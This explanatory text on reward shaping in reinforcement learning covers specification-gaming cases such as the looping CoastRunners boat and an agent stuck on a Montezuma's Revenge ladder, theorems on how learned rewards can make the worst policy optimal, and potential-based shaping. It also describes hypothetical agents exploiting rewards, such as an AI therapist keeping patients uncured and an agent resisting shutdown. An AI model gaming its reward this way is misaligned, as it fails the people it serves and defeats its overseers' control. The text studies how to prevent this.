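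An agent may postpone finishing a task to keep collecting a subgoal reward. The designers of an early soccer-playing agent rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly, since a shot at goal would have sent the ball out of reach and stopped the rewards. Teachers of reinforcement learning often retell this story, usually without figures, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle example.

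OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the most famous case, in which the agent both loops and postpones the end of the episode. Most people would say that the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that it would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

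DeepMind (2020) presented the boat as an example of a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That is slightly misleading, because the points for targets were the whole training reward, not an addition to a reward for finishing. The case therefore shows what can happen when subgoal rewards replace the outcome reward, but a designer can't use it to work out how large a subgoal bonus must be to outweigh an outcome reward. It also shows the danger of judging an agent by its training reward, since anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the boat raced better than people do.

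All three famous cases involve bonuses that the agent could collect repeatedly. Such failures may be easier for researchers to notice, rather than more common. It is obvious that something is wrong when a boat drives in circles while on fire. If an agent only takes a detour, it still reaches the goal, and its designer may never learn that a better route existed.

### Rewards for driving

Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of how common the subtler distortions are. Much of what matters about a drive, such as whether the car arrives, becomes clear only at the end, so designers are tempted to reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. They were confident that 13 of them used reward shaping and thought that two more arguably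 did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles, keep their distance from them, steer straight, or avoid changing lanes. These habits are reasonable but have obvious exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight used shaping, but none of them separated the shaping rewards from the reward for what the designers wanted or discussed whether shaping had changed the best policy. Only one described any harm. In that paper, cars in a racing video game did not find the best line around the track, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle. This kind of detour is easy to overlook because the cars still got around the track.

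The review also tested the reward functions by comparing two imagined drives. In one, the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Knox and colleagues assumed that any reasonable person would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how this happens. The car that crashes earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for the crash, for a total of 3, while the parked car earns 0.

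Like the bonus for the queen, these rewards determine how many subgoals make up for a failure, which here is a crash instead of a lost game. One of the reward functions in the slides gives 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle and −10 for a collision, so twenty overtakings make up for one crash. Even the two papers that passed the test penalize crashes lightly. One of them gives a car 1 for getting across an intersection, −10 for a collision and a small penalty for each step. Ignoring the step penalty, trying to cross has a positive expected return as long as the car crashes in fewer than one attempt in eleven. By the review's rough estimate, the most cautious of the nine reward functions would still favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

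These last figures concern whole reward functions, so they are only partly evidence about subgoals. Progress towards the destination is close to the true goal, and a drive that ends in a crash can outscore a parked car simply because the penalty for crashing is too small. Some designers may have had a reason to keep the penalty small. Under a realistic penalty, an agent that drives badly scores best by not driving at all, so it learns to stay parked and never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true weight as the agent gets better, so that training ends on the real requirement, as Skinner's did with the Dalmatian.

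The review found no spectacular loops in the driving papers. Knox and colleagues suspect that the designers had already removed them, because all eight research groups that explained their methods had used trial and error: they trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, changed the reward and tried again. In a survey of 24 experts that Knox reports, 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. A designer using trial and error will notice a car that drives in circles, but is less likely to notice one that overtakes somewhat too often. The method may even favour a harmful bonus because, as Knox and colleagues point out, the agent learns faster and the designer doesn't see that its best eventual performance has become worse. They recommend measuring the true return and the training return separately.

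The papers in the review are now at least five years old and describe the research of that period, not the cars on the road today. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found the same general problem, that work on autonomous driving put too little emphasis on designing the reward.

### How a slight error can produce the worst outcome

So far, a smaller bonus has usually meant a smaller loss. But Marklund and colleagues argue that in some tasks, a slight error in the reward function can make the worst possible behaviour optimal. The error they consider is conflation, in which a share β of the reward comes from value.

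Conflation alone isn't enough to cause harm. The argument also assumes that the agent can collect the large reward for the true goal only rarely, and that it can remain indefinitely in a promising but otherwise unrewarding state. Marklund and colleagues built a very small task that satisfies both assumptions. It has three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*, and it never ends, so the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step.

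The agent spends most of its time in the common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it chooses to move, it has only a small probability ε of leaving for the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there, it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better. Now suppose the designer changes only the reward in the instrumental state, from −1 to 1, to encourage the agent to enter it.

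| Policy | Average training reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the instrumental state and stay there | 1 | −1 |

The agent goes to the instrumental state and never leaves. This policy earns about five times as much training reward as the one the designer wanted, but it is the worst possible policy by the designer's true objective. The agent can be at the goal on at most one step in 102, so a reward of 20 there adds only about 0.2 to the average reward per step. The agent does better by staying in the instrumental state, where it earns 1 on practically every step.

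This error is slight. The instrumental state is one step from the goal, so its true value is nearly as high, at about 18.6 compared with 19.8 when the common state counts as 0. If a share β of the reward is replaced by value, the reward in the instrumental state becomes roughly −1 + 19.6β. This equals 1 when β is about 0.10, so nine-tenths of the reward function is still correct.

Staying becomes the best policy at a lower threshold, once the instrumental state's reward exceeds about 0.2, which happens when β reaches 0.061. The agent behaves exactly as the designer wants at 5% conflation and as badly as possible at 7%. There is no intermediate behavior, so a designer who increases a bonus gradually may get no warning.

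Theorem 1 generalises this within the three-state task. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the training reward has a true average of −1. How large M and how small ε must be depends on that minimum, so some conflation can be harmless in a given task. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, for example, 5% conflation does no harm. When M is large and ε is small, the tipping point is roughly β = 1/M + ε, so it falls as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to get back to.

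### When the reward comes from people's choices

OpenAI suggested several remedies for the boat, including having people evaluate its behavior. OpenAI thought a little of this feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from going in circles. Two more theorems by Marklund and colleagues show how a reward function learned from people can reintroduce the problem.

In the usual method, a person sees two short stretches of behaviour and chooses the better one. A program then finds a reward function that explains many such choices, on the assumption that the person compares only the rewards within the two stretches. But a sensible person also considers where each stretch leads. Most chess players comparing two moves would choose the one that leaves them in the better position, though neither move has won anything yet. Marklund and colleagues therefore model the person as judging each stretch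 by the sum of its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends.

The simplest case is a choice between two single moves from the same state, one leading to s and the other to s′. Let σ be the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The person chooses the move to s with probability σ(V*(s) − V*(s′)), while the program assumes that the probability is σ(r̂(s) − r̂(s′)). With unlimited data, the program can match the person's choices only if

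r̂(s) − r̂(s′) = V*(s) − V*(s′)

for every pair of states that the person compares. Theorem 2 follows: as long as a chain of comparisons connects every state to every other, the learned reward is just the value plus a constant. Conflation is then complete, with β = 1, though the person answered every question sensibly and the program fitted the answers perfectly.

In the task with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the program would learn rewards of 0, 18.6 and 19.8 for the three states, up to a constant. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns 18.6 on every step, and one that always moves averages less than 0.4. According to Theorem 3, complete conflation leads to the worst outcome for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as

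M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²).

For ε = 1/100, M only has to be greater than about 1.01. Even with ε = 1/2, when the agent could reach the goal every four steps, a reward of 2.4 at the goal is enough. So slight conflation can do this much harm only if the goal is rare and very valuable, but complete conflation can do it without those conditions.

The proof assumes that people know the true value of every state and judge one move at a time. When they judge longer stretches, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment still follows, but Theorem 3 does not cover this case. If people compare complete games, their choices depend only on what happened, because there is no future left to anticipate. The danger should therefore be greatest when people judge short fragments of a long task.

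The result also depends on what the program treats the choices as measuring. The *advantage* of an action is the return expected after taking it, minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it. The best action always has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. If the agent received the advantage as its reward, it would get about −1.19 for each step it stayed in the instrumental state, so it would move on. Knox and others, in a 2024 study cited by Marklund and colleagues, note that the optimal policies stay the same if the learned reward is exactly the advantage. In their experiments, however, agents did poorly when the learned reward was only close to it.

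### Which tasks are at risk

Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues expect the same effect in many larger tasks but leave a general theorem to future work. Changing the example shows how much the result depends on each premise.

Making the goal easier to reach can make the bonus harmless. The training reward is 1 per step for staying in the instrumental state and 21 per round for always moving, so staying is better only if a round takes more than 21 steps. With ε = 1/10, a round takes 12 steps on average, so always moving earns a training reward of 1.75 per step. The bonus is also harmless if ε stays at 1/100 but the agent has to leave the instrumental state after one step, because it then collects the bonus once per round on its way to the goal.

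The result also depends on giving a lot of weight to rewards in the distant future, as average reward per step does by weighting every step equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the instrumental state for ever would be worth 10 by the training reward. Moving on would be worth at least 19 (1 for the current step plus 0.9 × 20 for reaching the goal on the next), so the agent goes to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 100 and moving on only about 41, so in this task a more far-sighted agent behaves worse, staying in the instrumental state instead of going to the goal.

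Marklund and colleagues cite a more realistic example from a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends and the agent can earn no more reward. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits the argument because the agent can complete the level only once but can keep earning reward on the ladder indefinitely.

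Their other arcade example is less convincing, as they partly acknowledge. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and collected learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped towards him and missed. Marklund and colleagues infer that the learned reward also gave credit for almost catching him, which they regard as a different fault from conflation. Neither game tests the theorem, since nobody measured to what extent the learned reward mixed reward and value.

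The more serious examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, using a reward learned from therapists' transcripts. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then gradually extend the time. If the AI therapist is rewarded for each short period of resistance, it can keep collecting reward from a patient who never gets better, but not from one who is cured and leaves. In the other example, a designer wants an agent to shut down. If the agent is rewarded for steps towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. Marklund and colleagues expect the company behind the therapist to notice and fix the problem, but think another intermediate goal might then need another fix.

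In many tasks, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can reach it only once, and rewards from later episodes don't count towards its return. The risk that a subgoal reward changes the best policy then depends mainly on how often the agent can collect that reward before the episode ends. An agent is rewarded only once for picking up a key or opening a door, so at worst it takes a detour. The bicycle, however, could be rewarded for approaching its goal any number of times, and the boat could collect rewards from its targets repeatedly because they kept reappearing.

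In chess, whether the total subgoal reward is limited depends on the subgoal. The supply of queens limits what an agent can gain by capturing them. Control of the centre, the other subgoal in Sutton and Barto's warning, has no such limit if the designer rewards it on every move. If that reward is 0.01 per move and a win gives 1, holding the centre for an extra hundred moves gives the agent as much reward as winning. The agent then has a good reason to put off checkmate for as long as the rules allow.

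## Potential-based shaping

A bonus for capturing the queen stops being dangerous if the agent always has to give it back. Ng, Harada and Russell built a general method on this idea in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. On every move from a state s to the next state s′, the agent then receives a shaping reward on top of the usual one:

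F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ignoring discounting, the shaping reward is positive when the agent moves to a state the designer considers more promising and negative when it moves to a less promising one. The theorem is that, for any choice of Φ, the same policies are optimal with and without the shaping reward. Even if the designer's judgement is badly wrong, the potential may slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal.

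In the row of four states, for example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give the agent 3 for each step forward but now subtract 3 for each step back, so the agent no longer gains by going back and forth.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Each reward counts with its usual discount:

Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

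Step 2: γ · [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Step 3: γ² · [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears in step 1 with a plus sign and in step 2 with a minus sign, so it drops out. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) in steps 2 and 3, and to every later potential except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only the two ends remain:

total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

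If the task never ends, the first term approaches zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer can remove the term by giving every final state a potential of zero. In both cases, the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀).

The agent has no influence on where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount of return. The whole ranking of policies therefore stays the same. A policy whose return was 0.01 below the best is still 0.01 below it, which matters in practice because few agents find the best policy.

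The same sum works from any state in the middle of a run. If Q*(s, a) is the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the best. This is also true when outcomes are random, because the cancellation holds for each possible run and therefore for their average.

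### The queen with the bonus paid back

In the chess position with two moves, a plain bonus of 0.5 raised the capture's expected return from 0.6 to 1.1, above the quiet move's return of 1.

Now let Φ be 0.5 in every position where the opponent has no queen, and 0 in all other positions and at the end of the game, again with no discounting. Capturing the queen raises the potential from 0 to 0.5, so the agent receives 0.5. The potential stays at 0.5 until the game ends, when it drops to 0 and the agent loses 0.5, whether or not it has won. The expected return is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.6. In the quiet line the agent never takes the queen, so the potential stays at 0 and the return is 1. Both returns are the same as without any bonus, and they would be the same if Φ were 50 instead of 0.5.

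This potential also removes the agent's reason to let the opponent make new queens. When an enemy pawn becomes a queen, the potential falls from 0.5 to 0 and the agent loses what it had gained. Capturing the new queen only wins that amount back.

With discounting, the agent later loses slightly more shaping reward than it received. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the game lasts three steps, with the capture on the first step.

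| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward | Weight in the return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (capture) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.9 | −0.045 |
| 3 (end of game) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.81 | −0.405 |

After discounting, the contributions add up to zero. The agent gains 0.45 on the first step, then loses 0.05 on the second and 0.5 on the third. The extra 0.1 it loses is like interest on a loan, and it exactly offsets the advantage of receiving the 0.45 early.

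An easy mistake is to leave γ out of the formula and reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent would then gain 0.5 at once and lose 0.5 two steps later, which discounting reduces to 0.405. Its net gain would be 0.095, and in a game of forty steps it would be about 0.49, nearly the whole bonus.

### Rewarding the change instead of the state

A designer can score how promising each state is with a function Φ, then use Φ to reward the agent in two ways. Direct shaping gives the agent the current value of Φ at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards it for an improvement in Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws this distinction and tests both methods on a locomotion task.

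The difference is clearest when a subgoal can stay satisfied for many moves. A chess agent that receives a reward for every move on which it controls the centre of the board has a reason to delay checkmate. If control of the centre instead has a potential of 0.01, the agent receives 0.01 when it gains control and loses 0.01 when it gives up control or the game ends. These rewards add up to zero however long the agent keeps control, so they give it no reason to delay checkmate.

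The potential Φ can even be the true optimal value of each state. Rewarding the agent directly with these values is complete conflation, which can make the worst policy optimal, but rewarding changes in them leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With this shaping added to the original reward, the expected reward for an action equals its advantage, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

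Potential-based rewards can still look alarming on a single step. Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent stands still ten steps away. It receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, so standing there forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. But walking to the goal also brings shaping rewards with a discounted total of 10, since the total depends only on the starting state, and the agent gets the outcome reward as well. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common misstatement that going round in a loop earns no shaping reward. A loop can earn shaping reward, but the theorem shows that looping can't raise the total above what other behaviour would earn.

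### Why no other form is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which people often overstate. In Bahrpeyma's formulation, among added rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, only potential-based ones preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment or the original reward. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, also preserves the optimal policies in the tasks without an end that the theorem covers.) According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other change may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

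Without discounting, a reward based on a potential adds up to the same amount along every route between two states, just as the difference in height between two places on a map is the same by every route. If an added reward lacks this property, there are two routes between the same two states on which it adds up to different amounts, say 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second. One can then design a task in which the second route is better by 0.2 under the original reward, but the agent takes the first because the added reward favors it by 0.4.

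But the same added reward does no harm in a task where the second route is better by 0.6, or where the first is already better. For example, a plain queen bonus of 0.3 isn't potential-based, because the agent never gives it back, but the quiet move is still optimal in the position with two moves.

The early proofs of the converse relied on specially constructed environments. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a more general explanation. It writes the planning problem in terms of how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. If the added reward is potential-based, these frequencies cancel out of the total added reward, leaving only the potentials of the starting states. With other forms the frequencies generally remain, so the agent can increase the total by behaving differently. Someone who knows the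 exact transition probabilities can still find other harmless rewards, such as one whose expected amount is the same for every action in every state. Designers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know the environment that well, and in that case the potential-based form is the one they can trust in advance.

### Building a potential from subgoals

The theorem allows any potential, so a designer is free to base one on subgoals. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes an example in which an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal square. Every move costs 1, and 20% of the moves go in a random direction. The potential, as a presentation of the paper gives it, is

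Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is a rough estimate of how many steps it would take to reach the goal directly. The formula is a guess at the value of the state. With five stretches to cover, an agent that has completed n of them has 5 − n to go, and subtracting 0.5 assumes that it is halfway through the current one.

With t = 10, the potential starts at −9 and rises to −7, −5, −3 and −1 as the agent collects the flags. Each flag therefore brings a reward of 2, and reaching the goal, where the potential is 0, brings 1. These rewards look just like ordinary subgoal bonuses. In this task no later penalty cancels them, and none is needed, because every run that reaches the goal collects all the flags and earns the same total of 9.

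The state must include which flags the agent has collected, since its position alone doesn't determine n. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, handled this by letting the potential depend on the history h of states visited in the episode. Their potential is simpler:

Φ(h) = η · c(h)

Here c(h) is the number of subgoals the agent has achieved in order, and η is a constant the designer picks. The telescoping argument still works, since it requires only that the potential at the end of one step equal the potential at the start of the next.

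Okudo and Yamada asked ordinary people for the subgoals. Ten participants, half of them computer science students, each marked two subgoals for each of two navigation tasks. In one, the agent crosses a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, and a third of its actions fail. In the other, it pushes a ball past obstacles, as in a pinball machine. In a third task, a robot arm picks up a box and puts it somewhere else. Five other participants wrote down how they would teach the arm as if it were their child, and all five named the same two subgoals, reaching the box and grasping it.

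The experiments compared these subgoals with randomly chosen ones, no shaping, and a naive potential that is η on a subgoal state and 0 elsewhere. The table shows how much training the agents needed on average, in episodes for the first two tasks and in epochs, which are longer units of training, for the third.

| Task and standard to reach | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Naive potential |
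|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, goal in under 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Pinball, goal in under 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm, 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

Okudo and Yamada conclude that their method outperformed all the others. Its average results were better, but not all of the differences were statistically significant. Shaping with people's subgoals was significantly better than no shaping only in pinball. In the four rooms, the only significant differences were between the naive potential and all the other methods. On the robot arm, people's subgoals were significantly better than random subgoals and the naive potential.

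In the two navigation tasks, people's subgoals had no significant advantage over random ones. Okudo and Yamada suggest that this is because many random states happened to lie on a good route. About 65% did in the four rooms and 20% in pinball, compared with none for the robot arm.

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find that policy in a reasonable time. With the naive potential, an agent receives η when it reaches a subgoal and loses it on the next step. A potential that counts subgoals avoids this, because it stays high while the agent goes on to the next one. After 1,000 episodes in the four rooms, agents with the naive potential still took 552 steps on average, compared with about 19 for agents with the counting potential.

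More recently, designers have derived potentials from a simplified plan of the task. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025), an expert describes a task in coarse terms, such as picking up a key and opening a door. A program then finds the shortest plan from each coarse state to the goal, and the potential is minus the length of that plan. The designer doesn't have to choose a number for each subgoal, and the agent has a sensible potential even after it strays from the expected route.

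In their tests, the agent also received its next subgoal as an input, and tasks could take hundreds of steps. With a detailed description that divided the space into grid cells, the method had the highest success rate for a given amount of training. A rougher description, which recorded only the agent's room and what was nearby, was enough for the task with a key and a door. It helped little in single-room mazes, where it hardly distinguished one position from another.

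### Final states and time limits

The guarantee depends on the last term in the sum, γᴺΦ(s_N). If final states differ in potential and the agent can influence which one it reaches, it can influence its total shaping reward.

Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of 0, going to the first gives a shaped return of 1,000γ and going to the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent wrongly prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 900 and 109.

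The chess example fails in the same way. If the program leaves the potential at 0.5 after the game ends, the agent never loses the 0.5 it gained by capturing the queen, and the capture again has an expected return of 1.1, as it did with a plain bonus.

The original theorem is correct here because it treats the end of a task as a state that the agent enters and never leaves. If that state has a potential of 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the agent loses 0.05 on every step it remains there. The discounted losses add up to exactly 0.5, cancelling the state's potential. But most programs stop the episode as soon as the agent reaches the end, so the agent never incurs those losses. Setting the final potential to zero makes the whole correction on the last step.

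Grześ had proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final move, but later explained why that doesn't work. In the chess example, the agent would receive 0.5 for the capture, with nothing subtracted on the final move.

Without discounting, final states can share a nonzero potential because every ending then adds the same amount to the return. This is why the goal's potential of 9 is harmless in the presentation's row of four states. With discounting, even a shared nonzero potential changes the task. A final potential of 1 with γ = 0.9 adds 0.59 to the return if the episode ends on the fifth step and 0.35 if it ends on the tenth, so the agent has an extra reason to finish early.

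Time limits create final states that a designer may overlook. If training games stop after a hundred moves, the position after the hundredth move is a final state, so its potential has to be zero in that game. The same position can have its usual potential in a game that continues. If the final potential is not zero, an agent that has taken the queen can keep the shaping reward for the capture by playing on until time runs out.

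Okudo and Yamada's algorithm has this gap. Their proof sums rewards over an endless run, but their program stops at the goal and gives the final state a potential like any other state. In their four-rooms task, the reward for reaching the goal is 1, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.01, so an agent that achieves both subgoals keeps 0.02 at the end. That makes a detour of one extra step worthwhile, but not two. With η = 1 the agent would keep 2, which would justify a detour of more than a hundred steps. They did find that η = 1 hurt performance in this task, though that may have had other causes.

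In tasks that never end, the potential has to stay within fixed limits. If the agent can raise it by 20% on every step and γ is 0.9, the leftover term grows by 8% per step instead of shrinking, and the agent can earn more reward by raising the potential than by reaching the goal.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, or have a program estimate it from the agent's own experience. Some researchers believed that the agent could settle on a policy only after the potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. Each state needs the potential that it had when the agent was there:

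F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Suppose the potential for a missing enemy queen is 0.5 at the time of the capture, and the designer raises it to 0.8 before the agent's next move is complete. Without discounting, the agent receives 0.5 for the capture, then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on the next move, and loses 0.8 when the game ends. The total is still zero. If the program used the new figure for both states on the middle move, the agent would receive 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 there and end up 0.3 short.

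To demonstrate this, Devlin and Kudenko ran agents with random potentials that never stopped changing. They also showed that a changing potential can keep steering exploration throughout training, which a fixed one cannot. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a fixed potential has the same effect on simple learning methods as different starting estimates.

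The timing is harder to get right in many modern agents, because they store past steps in a memory and learn from each one repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to handle a stored step after the potential has changed. If the program updates the potential of the second state but keeps the old value for the first, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. If it recalculates both with the current potential, the reward is a valid shaping reward at that moment. But the agent then faces a slightly different problem after every revision, and the theorem does not cover how well it will learn from that sequence of problems.

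Bahrpeyma also cautions about potentials that depend on the agent's own estimates or memory. The sum still telescopes, but the resulting proof applies to a larger system that includes both the environment and the learner. It does not establish that the best policies in the original task are unchanged.

### Several agents learning together

When several agents learn at once, there may be no single best policy, because what is best for each depends on what the others do. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the earlier proofs to this case, showing that potential-based shaping neither creates nor removes Nash equilibria. While the other agents keep their policies fixed, they are in effect part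 of the environment, so the single-agent theorem applies and shaping does not change any agent's best replies.

However, a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents end up in. Grześ discusses a two-step game for two agents. The first agent can steer towards a safe ending, where both receive 9, or towards a choice in which both receive 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they pick different ones. Both the 9 and the 10 are equilibrium outcomes. Shaping changes what the agents try early on, so agents that would have settled for 9 may learn to coordinate on 10, or the reverse. With a single agent, this change in exploration only affects how it reaches the best policy, but a group may stay in whichever equilibrium it reaches first.

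The condition on final states matters here too. If the ending where both agents lose 10 has a large enough potential, and the program doesn't cancel that potential at the end of the game, reaching that ending becomes an equilibrium. In the original game, the first agent would do better by choosing the safe route.

### Other changes that preserve the best policy

Some useful rewards don't easily fit the potential-based form. Researchers often give agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, to encourage exploration, and these bonuses usually aren't differences in potential. Bahrpeyma reviews several corrections that Forbes and colleagues proposed for such bonuses. One correction allows any bonus but subtracts the full amount, adjusted for discounting, from the agent's reward by the end of the episode. The amount subtracted at any step can depend only on bonuses the agent has already received.

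Another correction uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus, reducing it where it would make a bad action look best and increasing it where it would make a good action look bad. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with this correction kept the benefit of the exploration bonus, while agents with earlier corrections did no better than those trained without the bonus. However, its guarantee is weaker because it assumes that training eventually settles on stable policies.

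In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise all the changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task with finitely many states that the agent can observe. They wanted to know when it matters that a program learning a reward from people's behaviour or choices cannot tell several candidate rewards apart. If all the candidates have the same optimal policies, an agent that will maximise the reward can safely use any of them.

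For a single task, many more reward changes than the potential-based ones leave the best actions unchanged. For example, a designer can alter the reward for transitions that never happen, or add a penalty to actions that were already inferior. Some of these changes affect agents that are not perfect maximisers. In one common model, which Skalse and colleagues include, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · advantage), where β sets how strongly it prefers better actions. Doubling every reward doubles the advantages and makes this agent favour better actions more strongly, although the best action stays the same. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every action in a state, so the advantages and this agent's behaviour do not change.

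However, a designer must already know a good deal about the solution to use the larger set. In the position with two moves, the limit of 0.4 on a safe queen bonus comes from the winning chances of both moves, and an agent that knew those chances would not need a bonus.

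## What subgoal rewards cost planners and learners

A bonus of 0.1 for the queen is below the limit of 0.4, so it leaves the best policy unchanged in the position with two moves. Capturing the queen has an expected return of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and the quiet move returns 1. But an agent has to estimate these returns by searching a limited number of moves ahead or learning from a limited number of games, so a bonus below the limit can still lead it to choose the worse move.

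### A lookahead of four moves

Consider a planner that knows the rules of chess and examines every line of play up to a certain number of its own moves, its lookahead. It adds up the rewards along each line and plays the first move of the best one. Suppose that the opponent's queen escapes unless the agent takes it at once, and that games after the capture last much longer than five moves. The planner then sees these totals:

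| Lookahead | Capture, no bonus | Quiet move, no bonus | Capture, bonus of 0.1 | Quiet move, bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 moves | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 moves | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

With the outcome reward alone, a planner with a lookahead of four rates the two moves equally. If it chooses between them at random, it plays the quiet move half the time. Checkmate is then only four moves away, so it finds the remaining moves. Its overall chance of winning is 0.8. With the bonus, it always takes the queen and wins with probability 0.6.

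Both planners need a lookahead of five to be sure of the right move. With a shorter lookahead, the planner without the bonus guesses, while the planner with the bonus always chooses wrongly. The bonus therefore lengthens the lookahead needed to avoid a systematic error.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't help. The earlier bound, that an agent gives up at most q in winning probability for each extra bonus, applies only to a policy with the highest training return. The short-sighted planner gives up 0.4 in winning probability for a bonus of 0.1, and would give up the same amount for a bonus of 0.001, because any positive bonus breaks a tie.

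The bonus is still often useful to planners, because an agent that can win a queen for nothing usually should. A planner that breaks ties this way will usually beat one that breaks them at random. The bonus hurts in the exceptions, such as positions where the best move is a quiet mating move or a sacrifice.

### Shaping as a score for the last position

Potential-based shaping later subtracts the bonus, but in this game it does so only at the end, which a planner that searches four moves ahead doesn't reach. Let Φ be 0.1 in positions where the opponent has no queen and 0 elsewhere. Within four moves, the capture earns 0.1 and the quiet move earns 0, just as with the plain bonus.

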